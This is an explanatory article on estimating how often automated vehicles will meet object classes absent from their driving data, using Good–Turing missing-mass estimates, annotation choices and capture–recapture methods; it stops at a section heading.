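# Estimating how often a vehicle will meet object types absent from its driving data

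## The question: what share of road encounters involves something never recorded

An automated vehicle uses an object detector, a program that finds objects in camera, radar or lidar data and assigns each one to a class such as car, cyclist or traffic cone. Engineers build the detector from driving recordings in which people have labelled the objects, so its list of classes is fixed before the vehicle sets out. Roads also contain objects that are not on the list. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a disco ball. A commentary in Communications of the ACM concludes that "there's always something new" after describing real cases, including a driverless car stuck in concrete and a Tesla that ran into a parked jet.

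Any finite set of driving recordings will lack some kinds of object, but that doesn't tell us how often a vehicle will meet one of them. It could be every hundred miles or every hundred million. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1940s, in studies of butterflies, ciphers and vocabularies. Their methods use only the collected data to estimate the combined probability of everything missing from it.

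People in the industry usually speak of "edge cases", a term that covers more than unrecorded object types. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes on vehicle safety, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. It may be, but the child is still a pedestrian, and every list of object classes includes pedestrians. Counting classes measures how often a vehicle meets an unrecorded type of object, but not how often a familiar type appears in a form the detector misreads.

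### Encounters, classes and the missing mass

An encounter is one vehicle meeting one physical object on one occasion, however many video frames show the object. An object class is a kind of thing on or near the road, defined by a stated list or rule. Let N be the number of encounters in a driving log and n(i) the number that belong to class i. Nobody observes the number S of classes that exist on the road, which ecologists call the richness, or the probability p(i) that the next encounter will belong to class i. The probabilities of all S classes add up to 1.

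A class with n(i) = 0 exists but has no encounter in the log, and is an unseen class. The missing mass M is the probability that the next encounter belongs to any unseen class:

M = the sum of p(i) over every class i with n(i) = 0.

Multiplying M by the number of encounters per mile gives the novelty rate, the expected number of encounters with unseen classes per mile driven.

The frequency counts come from the log. Of the classes in it, f1 appear exactly once (the singletons), f2 exactly twice (the doubletons), f3 three times, and so on. A class that appears k times accounts for k encounters, so the total number of encounters is N = f1 + 2f2 + 3f3 + … The log does not give f0, the number of unseen classes.

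An object class is "unseen" if it never appears in the log, whether or not it is on the detector's list. If the recordings contain three mattresses and "mattress" was never added to the list, the detector will fail on mattresses, but the class is not unseen, and someone could find it by reading through the log. The definition also assumes that future encounters follow the same probabilities as past ones, so a log made in Arizona in summer has no defined missing mass for Norway in winter.

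### Why the raw frequency of zero is wrong

Lee and Böhme (2024) pose the problem with an urn of coloured balls in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. After some draws, returning each ball to the urn, what is the probability that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn? Suppose the urn holds 100 balls in ten colours and twenty draws come out as follows.

| Colour | Balls in the urn | True probability | Times drawn | Raw frequency |
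|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 30 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Green | 10 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Six other colours, one ball each | 6 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The raw frequencies of the four colours drawn add up to 1, which leaves no probability for the other six. Someone who trusted them would rule out a new colour on the next draw, although the chance of one is about 1 in 17. The richness is 10, the number of unseen classes is 6, and the missing mass is 0.06. Twenty draws miss all six of the single balls 29 per cent of the time, so this result is not unusual.

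The probability missing from the bottom row has gone to the colours that did appear. Lee and Böhme show that, among samples of N draws that contain a class of probability p, the class's raw frequency averages p / (1 − (1 − p)^N). This average always exceeds p, and by the largest factor for the rarest classes. A colour with one ball in this urn, if it appears in twenty draws, has an average raw frequency of about 0.055, more than five times its true share.

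A common fix is to add a small amount to every count so that no class has a count of zero. Gale and Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, object that such fixes have no principled justification and can be "wildly inaccurate". In the urn example, adding 1 to the count of every colour requires guessing how many colours are undrawn, and the estimated missing mass depends far more on this guess than on the draws. The estimate is 1/25, or 0.04, with one undrawn colour, 6/30, or 0.20, with six (the correct number), and above 0.80 with a hundred.

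### How many are unseen, and how often any of them will appear

Richness and missing mass are easy to confuse because both concern what the log lacks, but they can move in opposite directions. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the missing mass for classes of road object, although researchers have made such estimates for types of traffic scenario. This section therefore uses an invented log of 20,000 miles, with 1,000,000 encounters (50 per mile) across 60 classes.

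If exactly one class is unseen and its probability is one in a million, the vehicle will meet it about once in 20,000 miles. This case is plausible, because a log of this size would miss such a class 37 per cent of the time. If instead a thousand classes are unseen, each with a probability of one in ten billion, their combined probability is one in ten million, and the vehicle will meet one of them about once in 200,000 miles. Ranking the two cases by the number of unseen classes would therefore put them in the wrong order, since the vehicle meets an unseen class a tenth as often in the second case.

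Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, places the missing mass and the number of unseen species at the ends of one scale, using the example of a collector planning a return trip. If the collector will catch only one specimen, the missing mass is the chance that it belongs to a new species. If the trip lasts forever, the number of new species is the total number of species minus those already collected. The practical question lies between these ends: how many new species will a trip of a given length yield? Eriksson distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will, and finds that people sometimes confuse the two. For a vehicle, the single-specimen case matters first, because its next encounter will happen even if the list of object types is incomplete.

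### From butterflies to ciphers to Shakespeare

Alexander Steven Corbet, a British naturalist, spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and afterwards asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a further expedition might bring. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) lists 620 species, of which Corbet had caught 118 once, 74 twice and 44 three times. Fisher answered with a formula for all the frequency counts, in which the number of species met r times is f1 multiplied by x^(r−1)/r, where x is a constant a little below 1. It gave 135, 67 and 45 for the first three counts. The fit was close, but it depended on an assumption about how abundance varies from species to species.

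Alan Turing got rid of that assumption while he was breaking German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, dates the work to that year or the one before (Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*). Turing reasoned from an urn model to the probability of a species that a sample contains r times, for any r, including species that it does not contain at all. He did not publish. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, did so with his permission and gave him a very large part of the credit. The formula now carries both names, and for unseen species it is the number of singletons divided by the sample size. (In the urn above that makes 1/20 against a true 0.06; with a single singleton, so near a match owes a lot to luck.)

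Good tried it on moths from a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. The trap caught 15,609 moths of 240 species, 35 of them singletons. The species missing from the trap therefore made up about 0.2 per cent of the moth population, with a standard error equivalent to about five singletons. Fisher's series also fitted the frequency counts very well but misdescribed the population. Good showed that it put the chance of two randomly chosen moths belonging to the same species at about 0.025, whereas the catch gave 0.039.

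Good was far more cautious about the number of species. He called it "largely metaphysical" in most applications, meaning that a sample can only narrow it to a very wide range. If there were 1,000 moth species in all, Fisher's series, cut off at some smallest frequency, would put the rarest at about one moth in a trillion, and checking that would take a sample of about ten times that many moths. The trap's catch was enough to estimate the unseen share to within a fraction of a per cent, but not to tell whether there were 300 species or 1,000.

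Another of his examples shows that rare classes can be numerous and still make up a small share of the total. A sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers contained 6,001 different words. A foreigner who learned them all would still find about 6.7 per cent of the words they read unfamiliar. One who learned only the 3,025 that occurred more than once, about half the vocabulary, would find 11.6 per cent unfamiliar, an increase of about five percentage points.

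Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew. His works run to 884,647 words and contain 31,534 different ones (counting "girl" and "girls" separately), of which 14,376 occur once. By Turing's formula, the chance that his next word would have been a new one is about 1.6 per cent. Efron and Thisted expected a newly found body of work of the same length to contain about 11,460 new words. For his whole vocabulary they could give only a lower limit, at least 35,000 words beyond those he used, and they showed why no upper limit is possible. If he had known a further million words, each so rare that its expected number of uses in all his works was one in a million, only about one of them would have appeared. The counts would look the same with or without the extra words, and so would the 1.6 per cent, because together those words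 would add only about one in 884,647 to it.

Enough driving can show that unrecorded object types, taken together, almost never appear, but no amount can rule out that a million such types exist. This is the main reason to estimate the missing mass of a driving log, which is the share of encounters that involve unrecorded types, rather than the richness, which is the total number of types.

### What rides on the answer for driving

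Developers have long dealt with surprises by driving until they find a failure, fixing it, and driving on. Whether this produces a safe vehicle depends on how the remaining surprises are distributed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make this approach unworkable. Slides by Koopman (2018) give the example of a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles, the tests show every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles, the tests show only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those lengthens the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

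Both worlds start with the same rate of surprise but have different numbers of kinds. That number matters here because it determines how fast the rate falls as miles accumulate. Koopman's figures are hypothetical, his "surprises" include more than new kinds of object, and he puts a question mark after the suggestion that surprises on real roads have a heavy-tailed distribution.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that industry standards concentrate on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, and that removing the human driver in an open world greatly widens what a safety case has to cover. Engineers cannot list an unseen class as an identified hazard, but they can estimate, with an upper limit, how often the vehicle will meet anything not on the list. Some developers already argue in a similar way. Kodiak, which builds driverless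 trucks, says that it counts a lack of evidence against the vehicle in its risk assessment, which pushes the company to test scenarios it has explored too little. It also says that proving a very low rate of severe collisions through the volume of testing alone, on the road or in simulation, would be infeasible.

A tester who counted how often each kind of surprise occurred could tell Koopman's two worlds apart without knowing how many kinds either contains. Each world produces about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If kinds arise independently, the world with 100 kinds produces practically no singletons (kinds seen exactly once), because nearly every kind has turned up several times. The world with 100,000 kinds produces about 990. Dividing 990 singletons by 1,000 surprises gives 0.99, which matches the 99 per cent of the original surprise rate that remains after the engineers have fixed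 everything they found.

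## Deciding what counts as a class and counting the encounters

Counting singletons requires deciding which objects belong to the same class and what counts as one encounter. Corbet's task was easier because naturalists had already sorted butterflies into species and each specimen was one insect. A driving log may contain three hundred video frames of a delivery tricycle with a refrigerator strapped to it. The analyst has to decide whether that is a tricycle or a class of its own, and whether it is one observation or three hundred. Both decisions change the estimated missing mass, and a bad choice in either can reduce it to zero.

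### How finely to divide the classes

Merging two classes, a and b, can never raise the missing mass, because the merged class is unseen only when the log contains neither of them:

- If the log contains both or neither, merging changes nothing. The two contribute 0 in the one case and p(a) + p(b) in the other, merged or separate.
- If the log contains only a, the separate classes contribute p(b) and the merged class contributes 0.

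Merging classes also cannot increase the number of singletons, the classes encountered exactly once. A merged class is a singleton only if one of its parts was already a singleton and the other had no encounters. Merging a singleton with another class in the log removes at least one singleton.

A list with the single class "object" has a missing mass of zero after the first encounter, while a list that treats every physical object as its own class makes nearly every encounter new and puts the missing mass close to 1. A team can get almost any value in between by choosing the list, so a missing mass can't be interpreted without its class list, and two companies can compare theirs only if they use the same list.

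Existing class lists vary widely. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used driving data set of that name, compared 16 driving data sets and found between 3 and 152 classes in each. The Waymo Open data set has four. Its annotators label every recognisable vehicle as "vehicle", according to *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a collection of unusual road objects. The first excavator in a log therefore adds no new class under Waymo's list, but it does under the nuScenes list, which has 23 classes and separates construction vehicles from trucks and bendy buses from rigid ones.

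How finely to divide objects into classes should probably depend on what the vehicle has to do. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenAD* that a driving system needs an accurate description of an object to work out whether the vehicle could collide with it, whether it might suddenly move and whether it blocks part of the road. This suggests putting two objects in different classes when the vehicle should respond to them differently, or when a detector trained on one would often miss the other. A plastic bag and a rock of the same size would then be in different classes, but a red car and a blue car would be in the same one. OpenAD also contains harder cases, such as cars with their doors open, bicycles hanging from the backs of cars and motorcycles under rain covers. A rule can settle these, but the team has to choose it before counting. Otherwise, a team that notices an odd trailer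 in the log can change the number of singletons (classes seen exactly once) by deciding whether to give that trailer its own class.

A rule for what counts as a corner case works better than a list of examples. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point to an earlier scheme that classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that let drivers hand over control operate only in traffic jams. They define a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so it stops being one once engineers add similar samples. This definition covers unknown variants of familiar categories as well as unknown categories, so it still needs a rule for when a variant is different enough to count.

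Catch-all classes hide new object types. The nuScenes list has "debris", and CODA has "misc" for objects that annotators could not recognise or categorise. Each merges many classes, so, as in the proof, once a log contains a mattress labelled "debris", the first ladder with that label does not count as a new class. Estimating how often new types appear therefore requires identifying the objects within these classes.

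Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied the effect of dividing real data into finer states, though their data came from wearable motion sensors. Their blind-spot mass is the combined probability of all states with fewer than τ observations, where τ is the number an engineer considers enough. At τ = 1 it equals the missing mass. They used 1,533 five-second windows from two people in PAMAP2, a public data set recorded by sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six steps, gave 44 states, and adding three levels of movement intensity gave 78. Both refinements produced a larger blind-spot mass than activity alone, even though the windows were the same.

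Pal and colleagues show the size of that rise only in a chart, but another of their data sets gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. It has 1,674 windows of sensor data covering 12 activities. The five activities whose counts they print have between 122 and 307 windows each and 829 together, so about half of the windows or more belong to activities with far more than five observations. When they divided the same windows finely by orientation and intensity, 95 per cent of the probability fell in states with fewer than five observations. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. This is weak evidence, because they chose how finely to divide the sensor states and a coarser division would have given a lower figure.

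None of these results measures the missing mass. Pal and colleagues set out the Good–Turing estimate in their theory but computed their results from raw frequencies, giving a state with k of the n windows a probability of k/n. A state with no windows therefore gets a probability of zero, so the blind-spot mass at τ = 1 is zero for any data. Their figure for τ = 5 is the share of recorded windows that belong to states recorded one to four times, which leaves out every state missing from the recordings.

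### What counts as one observation

The sensor windows in that work also overlap, since each starts 2.5 seconds after the one before. A single one-minute walk produces 23 windows. One visit to a state can therefore make it look well covered, and driving video has the same problem.

Each of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes lasts 20 seconds, and annotators drew a box around every listed object in two frames per second. Suppose a data set made this way contains one horse-drawn carriage, which the vehicle follows for a whole scene. The carriage gets up to 40 boxes. If it gets all 40, counting boxes records a class met 40 times, which adds one to f40 and nothing to f1. If every other rare object also stays in view for a second or more, no class has exactly one box. The Good–Turing estimate, f1 divided by the number of observations, is then zero, even though the vehicle met a class exactly once.

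The real counts show the same thing. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that summarises nuScenes, lists 493,322 boxes for cars, 395 for personal mobility devices and 49 for ambulances, the rarest class. Since no class has fewer than 49 boxes, an estimate made from boxes would be exactly zero. (The card's total of 1,166,187 boxes is lower than the 1.4 million that Caesar and colleagues report, and the card does not explain the gap. Its ratio of commonest to rarest class, about 10,000 to 1, agrees with theirs.)

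A track, which joins the boxes of one object from frame to frame, is much closer to an encounter than a single box is. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how every box in nuScenes carries an identifier for its object, so anyone with the data can count tracks. But according to Scale AI's *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes*, the identifiers follow an object only within a scene, so an ambulance that stays beside the vehicle as one scene ends and the next begins gets two tracks. The 49 ambulance boxes must come from at least two tracks, because a scene has only about 40 labelled frames. They could show two ambulances, or one ambulance in two scenes, in which case the class would be a singleton.

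The next table compares five possible units for an invented case. A vehicle follows a boat on a trailer for 20 seconds, loses sight of it behind a bus, and then follows it for another 10 seconds.

| Unit of observation | Count for the boat | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled box | 60 | A rare object looks common |
| Track | 2 | A moment out of sight splits one object in two |
| Encounter | 1 | Someone has to join the tracks |
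| Trip | 1 | Ten different boats on the same trip also count as 1 |
| Kilometre | 1 or 2 | A boundary between kilometres can split one object in two |

The encounter is the right unit for the missing mass, which concerns the next object the vehicle meets. Counting encounters requires a written rule for joining tracks, for example that two tracks of the same class belong to one encounter if they are close in place and time. A skip that stands on the same street for a month produces a new encounter every time the vehicle passes, but these encounters are hardly independent.

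Counting by trip or by kilometre estimates a different quantity. If a class counts once for each trip on which it appears, the number of classes found on exactly one trip, divided by the number of trips, estimates how many new classes the next trip will bring. Unlike the missing mass, this estimate is not a probability and can exceed 1. Counting by trip suits objects that appear in batches, such as a spilled load, because the whole batch counts once.

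With the Good–Turing estimate, counting errors among common objects do not change the estimated number of new-class encounters per mile. That rate is the estimated missing mass, f1/N, times the encounters per mile, N/miles, so N cancels and leaves f1/miles. In the invented log, a tracker that split every common object into two tracks would nearly double N and nearly halve the estimated missing mass, but the rate would stay the same. A team can therefore concentrate on correcting the counts of rare objects, which have few enough tracks to join by hand.

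### Why a fixed label list cannot produce the counts

Even a perfect count of tracks misses objects that nobody boxed. Caesar and colleagues had their annotators label 23 classes, from cars and adults to animals, strollers and ambulances. An object that fits none of them gets no box, so the annotations don't record the encounter. A team chooses classes that it expects to have enough examples to train and test a detector, so a class that turns up once in the recordings is unlikely to be on the list. The absence of singletons then reflects how the team wrote the list and is not evidence that rare objects are missing from the road.

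Preparing the data for a benchmark narrows the list further. *nuScenes* (2020) merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, according to its supplementary material, which left 10 classes for the detection task. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Nine classes became "void": animals, debris, pushable and pullable objects, bicycle racks, ambulances, police vehicles, personal mobility devices, strollers and wheelchairs. According to the data card, these nine account for 33,778 boxes, or 2.9 per cent of the total. Pushable and pullable objects alone have 24,605 boxes, so the threshold cannot be the only reason for the removals. This step makes sense for comparing detectors, but it removes the rare classes, which an estimate of novelty depends on.

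The choice of scenes also distorts the frequencies. Caesar and colleagues started from 15 hours of driving over 242 kilometres and picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand, about five and a half hours in all. One reason for picking a scene was that it contained a rare class such as an ambulance or an animal, so ambulances are more common in nuScenes than on the roads where the cars drove. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 still images, Fong and colleagues chose about three quarters of the images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes and bad conditions. They drew the rest uniformly. Only that last quarter could be used to estimate how often the classes appear in the recordings, and even there the annotators worked from the same closed list.

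### Mining recordings for objects that nobody listed

Li and colleagues went back to such recordings to find what the annotators had left out. They built CODA from three data sets: KITTI (recorded in Germany), nuScenes, and ONCE (a million scenes from Chinese cities). An object qualified if it blocked, or was about to block, the vehicle's path and was either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one. The usual classes came from another data set, SODA10M: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

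1. They removed the ground from the lidar points (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). This also removed small things on the ground such as tin cans and branches.
2. An algorithm grouped the remaining points into objects. For each pair of neighbouring points, it measured the angle between the longer of their two laser beams and the line joining the points, and it assigned both to the same object if that angle was above a set threshold.
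3. They projected each group onto the camera image and drew a box around it, leaving out groups that were too small or too far away.
4. A second program labelled the parts of the image that showed background, such as buildings, vegetation and sky, and they discarded boxes that mostly covered it.
5. A detector trained on millions of similar scenes marked the common objects, and they discarded boxes that overlapped these.
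6. About 10 per cent of the scenes still had a box. People looked through these and kept 1,057, roughly one scene in a thousand.
7. A model that matches pictures with words suggested a class for each object. Annotators corrected the classes and boxes and added objects that the earlier steps had missed, and two other annotators checked the work of each.

For KITTI and nuScenes, they skipped the automatic steps and started from uncommon objects that the original annotators had already labelled, which gave 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. The finished set has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 objects in 34 classes, and more than 90 per cent of the objects are outside the usual six classes. Most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, while some classes have only a few examples. Li and colleagues later added 8,711 scenes with more than 28,000 objects.

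OpenAD, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, relies more on cameras because lidar alone cannot pick out cables or nails close to the road surface, or signboards on a wall. Xia and colleagues ran a multimodal language model, a program that takes images as well as text, over the validation and test portions of five driving data sets to flag scenes with unusual objects. People then filtered the scenes and drew flat boxes around the objects. To make three-dimensional boxes, the researchers grouped the lidar points, matched each flat box to a group and corrected the result by hand. Where no group matched, they drew the box themselves, using several camera views. The language model then named each object. The researchers had compared three models on 30 difficult examples, and the best combination of model and instructions reached about 90 per cent accuracy on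 the whole set. People checked every stage.

OpenAD has 2,000 scenes, each with at least one unusual object that the original annotators had not labelled. The researchers labelled 6,597 such objects and kept 13,164 common ones from the original annotations. They report 206 classes, in one place for all 19,761 objects and in another for the unusual ones alone. CODA has nearly as many unusual objects, 5,937, but only 34 classes. The two collections used different recordings and search methods, but much of the gap in class counts probably comes from naming. CODA's annotators used broad classes such as "machinery" and "debris", while OpenAD's labels are free descriptions.

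Both collections show that recordings labeled with a closed list of classes contain many objects that are not on the list. Neither can be used to estimate the missing mass, because the researchers chose scenes that contained unusual objects and counted objects in selected images, so one spilled load could appear in several scenes. A team could run the same kind of search over every mile of its own log and count encounters. It would also have to report its search settings, because they affect the count. When Li and colleagues varied how much of a box could overlap the background before they discarded it, the number of candidate objects in the CODA scenes from ONCE ranged from 412 to 2,315, with 1,522 at the setting they used.

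### False singletons from wrong labels

A mislabelled object can look like a class met once. Suppose that annotators label 999,990 encounters in the invented log correctly and give each of the other ten, all ordinary cars and signs, a name that appears nowhere else. These mistakes add ten singletons, which falsely raise the estimated rate by one new-class encounter every 2,000 miles. The annotators' error rate is one in 100,000, far lower than the 10 per cent error rate of OpenAD's language model before people checked its work.

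Annotators can also make the opposite error, filing a rare object under a common class and so removing a singleton. This happens less often because there are far fewer rare objects to mislabel. If the log contained ten true singletons and annotators misfiled one in ten of them, the count would fall by only one. Small error rates therefore tend to push the estimate up.

Free descriptions add another kind of false singleton. If one annotator writes "dustbin" and another writes "trash can", a class met twice is counted as two classes met once each. Xia and colleagues had the same problem when scoring detectors and solved it by computing how similar two names are in meaning and accepting a match above a set threshold. The threshold also determines how finely the classes are divided, so the rule for classes should state it.

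The easiest remedy is to have people check every singleton, since there are usually few. This removes false singletons but misses true ones that annotators filed under common classes. To find those, someone also has to recheck a random sample of the other encounters. Checking only the singletons can lower the estimate but never raise it, which is the wrong bias for a safety argument.

### Objects that nobody recorded

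Some objects are missing from a dataset's annotations. Fong and colleagues found several missing annotations when they made videos of every nuScenes scene with the boxes drawn in. They also discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. Automatic searches miss much more. Li and colleagues tested their CODA search on unusual objects that people had labelled in KITTI. Even with a lenient standard for how well a box had to fit, the search found 39.6 per cent of the medium-sized objects and 63.9 per cent of the large ones.

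Missed objects bias the estimate downwards, by an amount that one can calculate. Let d be the probability that the search records a rare object when the vehicle meets one, and let N be the true number of encounters. A class of probability p then has N × p × d records on average. For a rare class, the chance of no record is about e^(−Npd), and the chance of exactly one is about Npd × e^(−Npd). Adding up over all the classes gives

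expected f1 / N = d × (the sum of p × e^(−Npd)),

and the sum in brackets is the expected probability that the next encounter belongs to a class with no record. The estimate is therefore too low by the factor d. If the search records 40 per cent of rare objects, the true figure is two and a half times the estimate, and the same goes for the rate per mile. The calculation assumes that d is the same for all rare classes. With different values, the estimate leans towards classes that are easy to record, and a class with d = 0 never adds to f1 at all.

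### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch estimates the share of all the fish that they marked. Two different searches of the same driving log can play the part of the two catches. Suppose search A finds nA objects outside the class list, search B finds nB, and m of these are the same objects. If the searches miss objects independently, m/nB estimates the share of all such objects that A finds. The total is then about

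nA / (m/nB) = nA × nB / m.

In an invented example, two searches each find 100 objects, and 50 of those objects are found by both. The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. Together the searches found 150 different objects, so they missed about 50. The combined d is 150/200, or 0.75, so the singleton estimate has to be multiplied by 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The searches should differ as much as possible. CODA's search depends on the shapes that lidar measures, so a good second search would use images and words. *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses one as the first stage of a system that improves detectors automatically. A captioning model describes an image in detail, and the program compares the objects in the description with the detector's class list and its predictions. Any object that appears only in the description is a candidate for a missing class. Having a person watch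 a random sample of the video would be an even better second search. The person can miss some objects, as long as those misses are unrelated to the program's.

In practice the misses will usually be related. If 100 of 200 objects are large and near and the other 100 are small and distant, each search might find 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Each search still finds 100 objects, but the two now have 64 + 4 = 68 in common. If instead 100 of the objects are tall and 100 are flat, and A finds 80 per cent of the tall ones and 20 per cent of the flat ones while B does the reverse, they have only 32 in common.

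| How the misses are related | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Missed by both (estimated) | Missed by both (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Both miss the same objects | 68 | 147 | 200 | 15 | 68 |
| Each finds what the other misses | 32 | 312 | 200 | 144 | 32 |

Shared weaknesses are more dangerous because they make the record look nearly complete. In the second row, the two searches together appear to have found 90 per cent of the objects but have actually found 66. Darkness, distance and obstruction affect every search of the same recordings, and programs trained on similar pictures are likely to fail on similar objects. Liang and colleagues found that a leading detector that accepts any class name scored below 10 on novel classes in driving data, on a 100-point scale of average precision, against more than 40 on a general collection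 of pictures. They suspect this is because street objects are small and far away in the images, and a captioning model may well do poorly on the same objects.

Splitting the objects by whatever causes both searches to miss the same ones corrects the estimate. In the second row, treating large and small objects separately gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 large objects and 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 small ones, which is correct. A team can split by size, distance and lighting, but each group needs enough objects that both searches found, and the team can't split by a cause it hasn't recognised. The team also has to remove false detections from both lists before matching them, because a shadow that only one search reports inflates the total. The matching has to be careful too, because missing five of the 50 matches in the first row raises the estimated total from 200 to 222.

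The overlap gives no information about objects that neither search could record. If 100 thin cables, invisible to both searches, lay among the 200 objects in the first row, every count would be the same and the estimated total would still be 200. Staged trials can measure d for such objects directly. People put known objects on a road, drive past and count how many the searches record. Li and colleagues mention an existing data set, Lost and Found, that shows small objects in artificial scenes and could serve for such a trial. The result applies only to the kinds of object that someone thought to put on the road.

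## Computing the estimate from classes seen once

Once a team has fixed its class list and counted encounters rather than video frames, it can compute the Good–Turing estimate by dividing the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of encounters. This approximates the share of future encounters that will involve classes missing from the log. A short argument explains why this works and shows how far off the estimate can be on average.

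### The example log

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for road-object classes, so the figures below come from the invented log of 20,000 miles and 1,000,000 encounters. The closest work is the sensor study by Pal and colleagues, who say that few people have connected such estimates to the risk of deploying a machine-learning system.

The log contains 60 classes. Thirty of them, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, have more than 20 encounters each. The other 30 are rare. If fk is the number of classes the vehicle met exactly k times, then f1 = 12, f2 = 7, f3 = 5, f4 = 3, f5 = 2 and f6 = 1. The rare classes account for only 69 of the million encounters, but those 69 provide almost all the information in the log about unseen classes.

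### Leaving out one encounter at a time

An analyst could measure novelty directly by hiding the last 1,000 miles of the log and counting the encounters there whose class does not appear in the first 19,000 miles. In this log the count would usually be zero or one, and it would change if the analyst hid a different stretch.

Hiding a single encounter makes better use of the data. The analyst removes one encounter, checks whether its class appears among the other 999,999, puts it back, and repeats this for every encounter in the log. Statisticians call this leave-one-out cross-validation, and Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, shows that it leads straight to the Good–Turing formula:

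- If the hidden encounter is a car, many other cars remain, so its class is not new.
- If it is one of two encounters with a horse-drawn carriage, the other one remains, so its class is not new either.
- If it is the only encounter with a class, nothing of that class remains, and the encounter counts as new.

An encounter therefore counts as new exactly when its class is a singleton. That happens f1 times in N trials, so the estimated missing mass is

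f1 / N = 12 / 1,000,000 = 0.000012.

At 50 encounters per mile, the novelty rate is 0.0006 per mile, or one encounter with an unseen class about every 1,700 miles. A vehicle driving 100 miles a day would have such an encounter roughly every 17 days.

The method uses each hidden encounter to represent the vehicle's next one. This is valid if all encounters, past and future, are independent draws with the same class probabilities.

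In *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni consider a sample in which every observation belongs to a different class. The Good–Turing estimate is then N/N = 1, which fits the common-sense view that the next observation will very probably be new. If a log has no singletons, the estimate is zero even though unseen classes may exist, so it needs to be reported with an upper limit.

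### The exact average and the bias

The missing mass depends on which classes the vehicle happened to meet, so it varies from log to log, as does f1/N. Their averages can be compared over many logs recorded under the same conditions.

A class of probability p turns up exactly once in N encounters with probability N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). The one encounter can fall in any of N places, and the other N − 1 encounters must all belong to other classes. Adding this up over the classes gives the average number of singletons, and dividing by N gives

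average of f1/N = the sum of p × (1 − p)^(N−1) over all classes.

The same class is absent from a log of N − 1 encounters with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), and when absent it adds p to the missing mass. The right-hand side is therefore exactly the average missing mass after N − 1 encounters, for any number of classes and any set of probabilities.

The log has N encounters rather than N − 1, and that is the only source of bias. Subtracting the average missing mass after N encounters leaves

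bias = the sum of p² × (1 − p)^(N−1) over all classes,

an expression that Lee and Böhme also derive. No term is negative, so on average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer direction for a vehicle.

The bias is also at most 1/N. Each term in the sum is a class's probability p multiplied by p × (1 − p)^(N−1). *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) uses the standard result that this second factor is largest when p = 1/N, where it is at most 1/N. Since the class probabilities add up to 1, the whole sum is at most 1/N.

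We can check the estimate by direct calculation for the urn of 100 balls from the opening section. Averaged over all possible sets of twenty draws, f1/20 is 0.082 and the missing mass is 0.079. The difference of about 0.003 is well below the limit of 1/20, or 0.05.

For the example log, the limit on the bias is one in a million, a twelfth of the estimate. The actual bias is far smaller. It equals the average amount by which one more encounter lowers the missing mass, which *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of generative models, estimates as 2 × f2 / N². With f2 = 7, this is 14 in a trillion, about a millionth of the estimate. The limit is much larger because it also covers logs in which every class is so rare that the vehicle expects to meet it about once. In this log, the thirty common classes hold nearly all the probability and add almost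 nothing to the bias.

Chance matters much more. The typical error is about 5 in a million on an estimate of 12 in a million, according to the main term of Skorski's formula for the mean squared error.

### Classes met once, twice or three times

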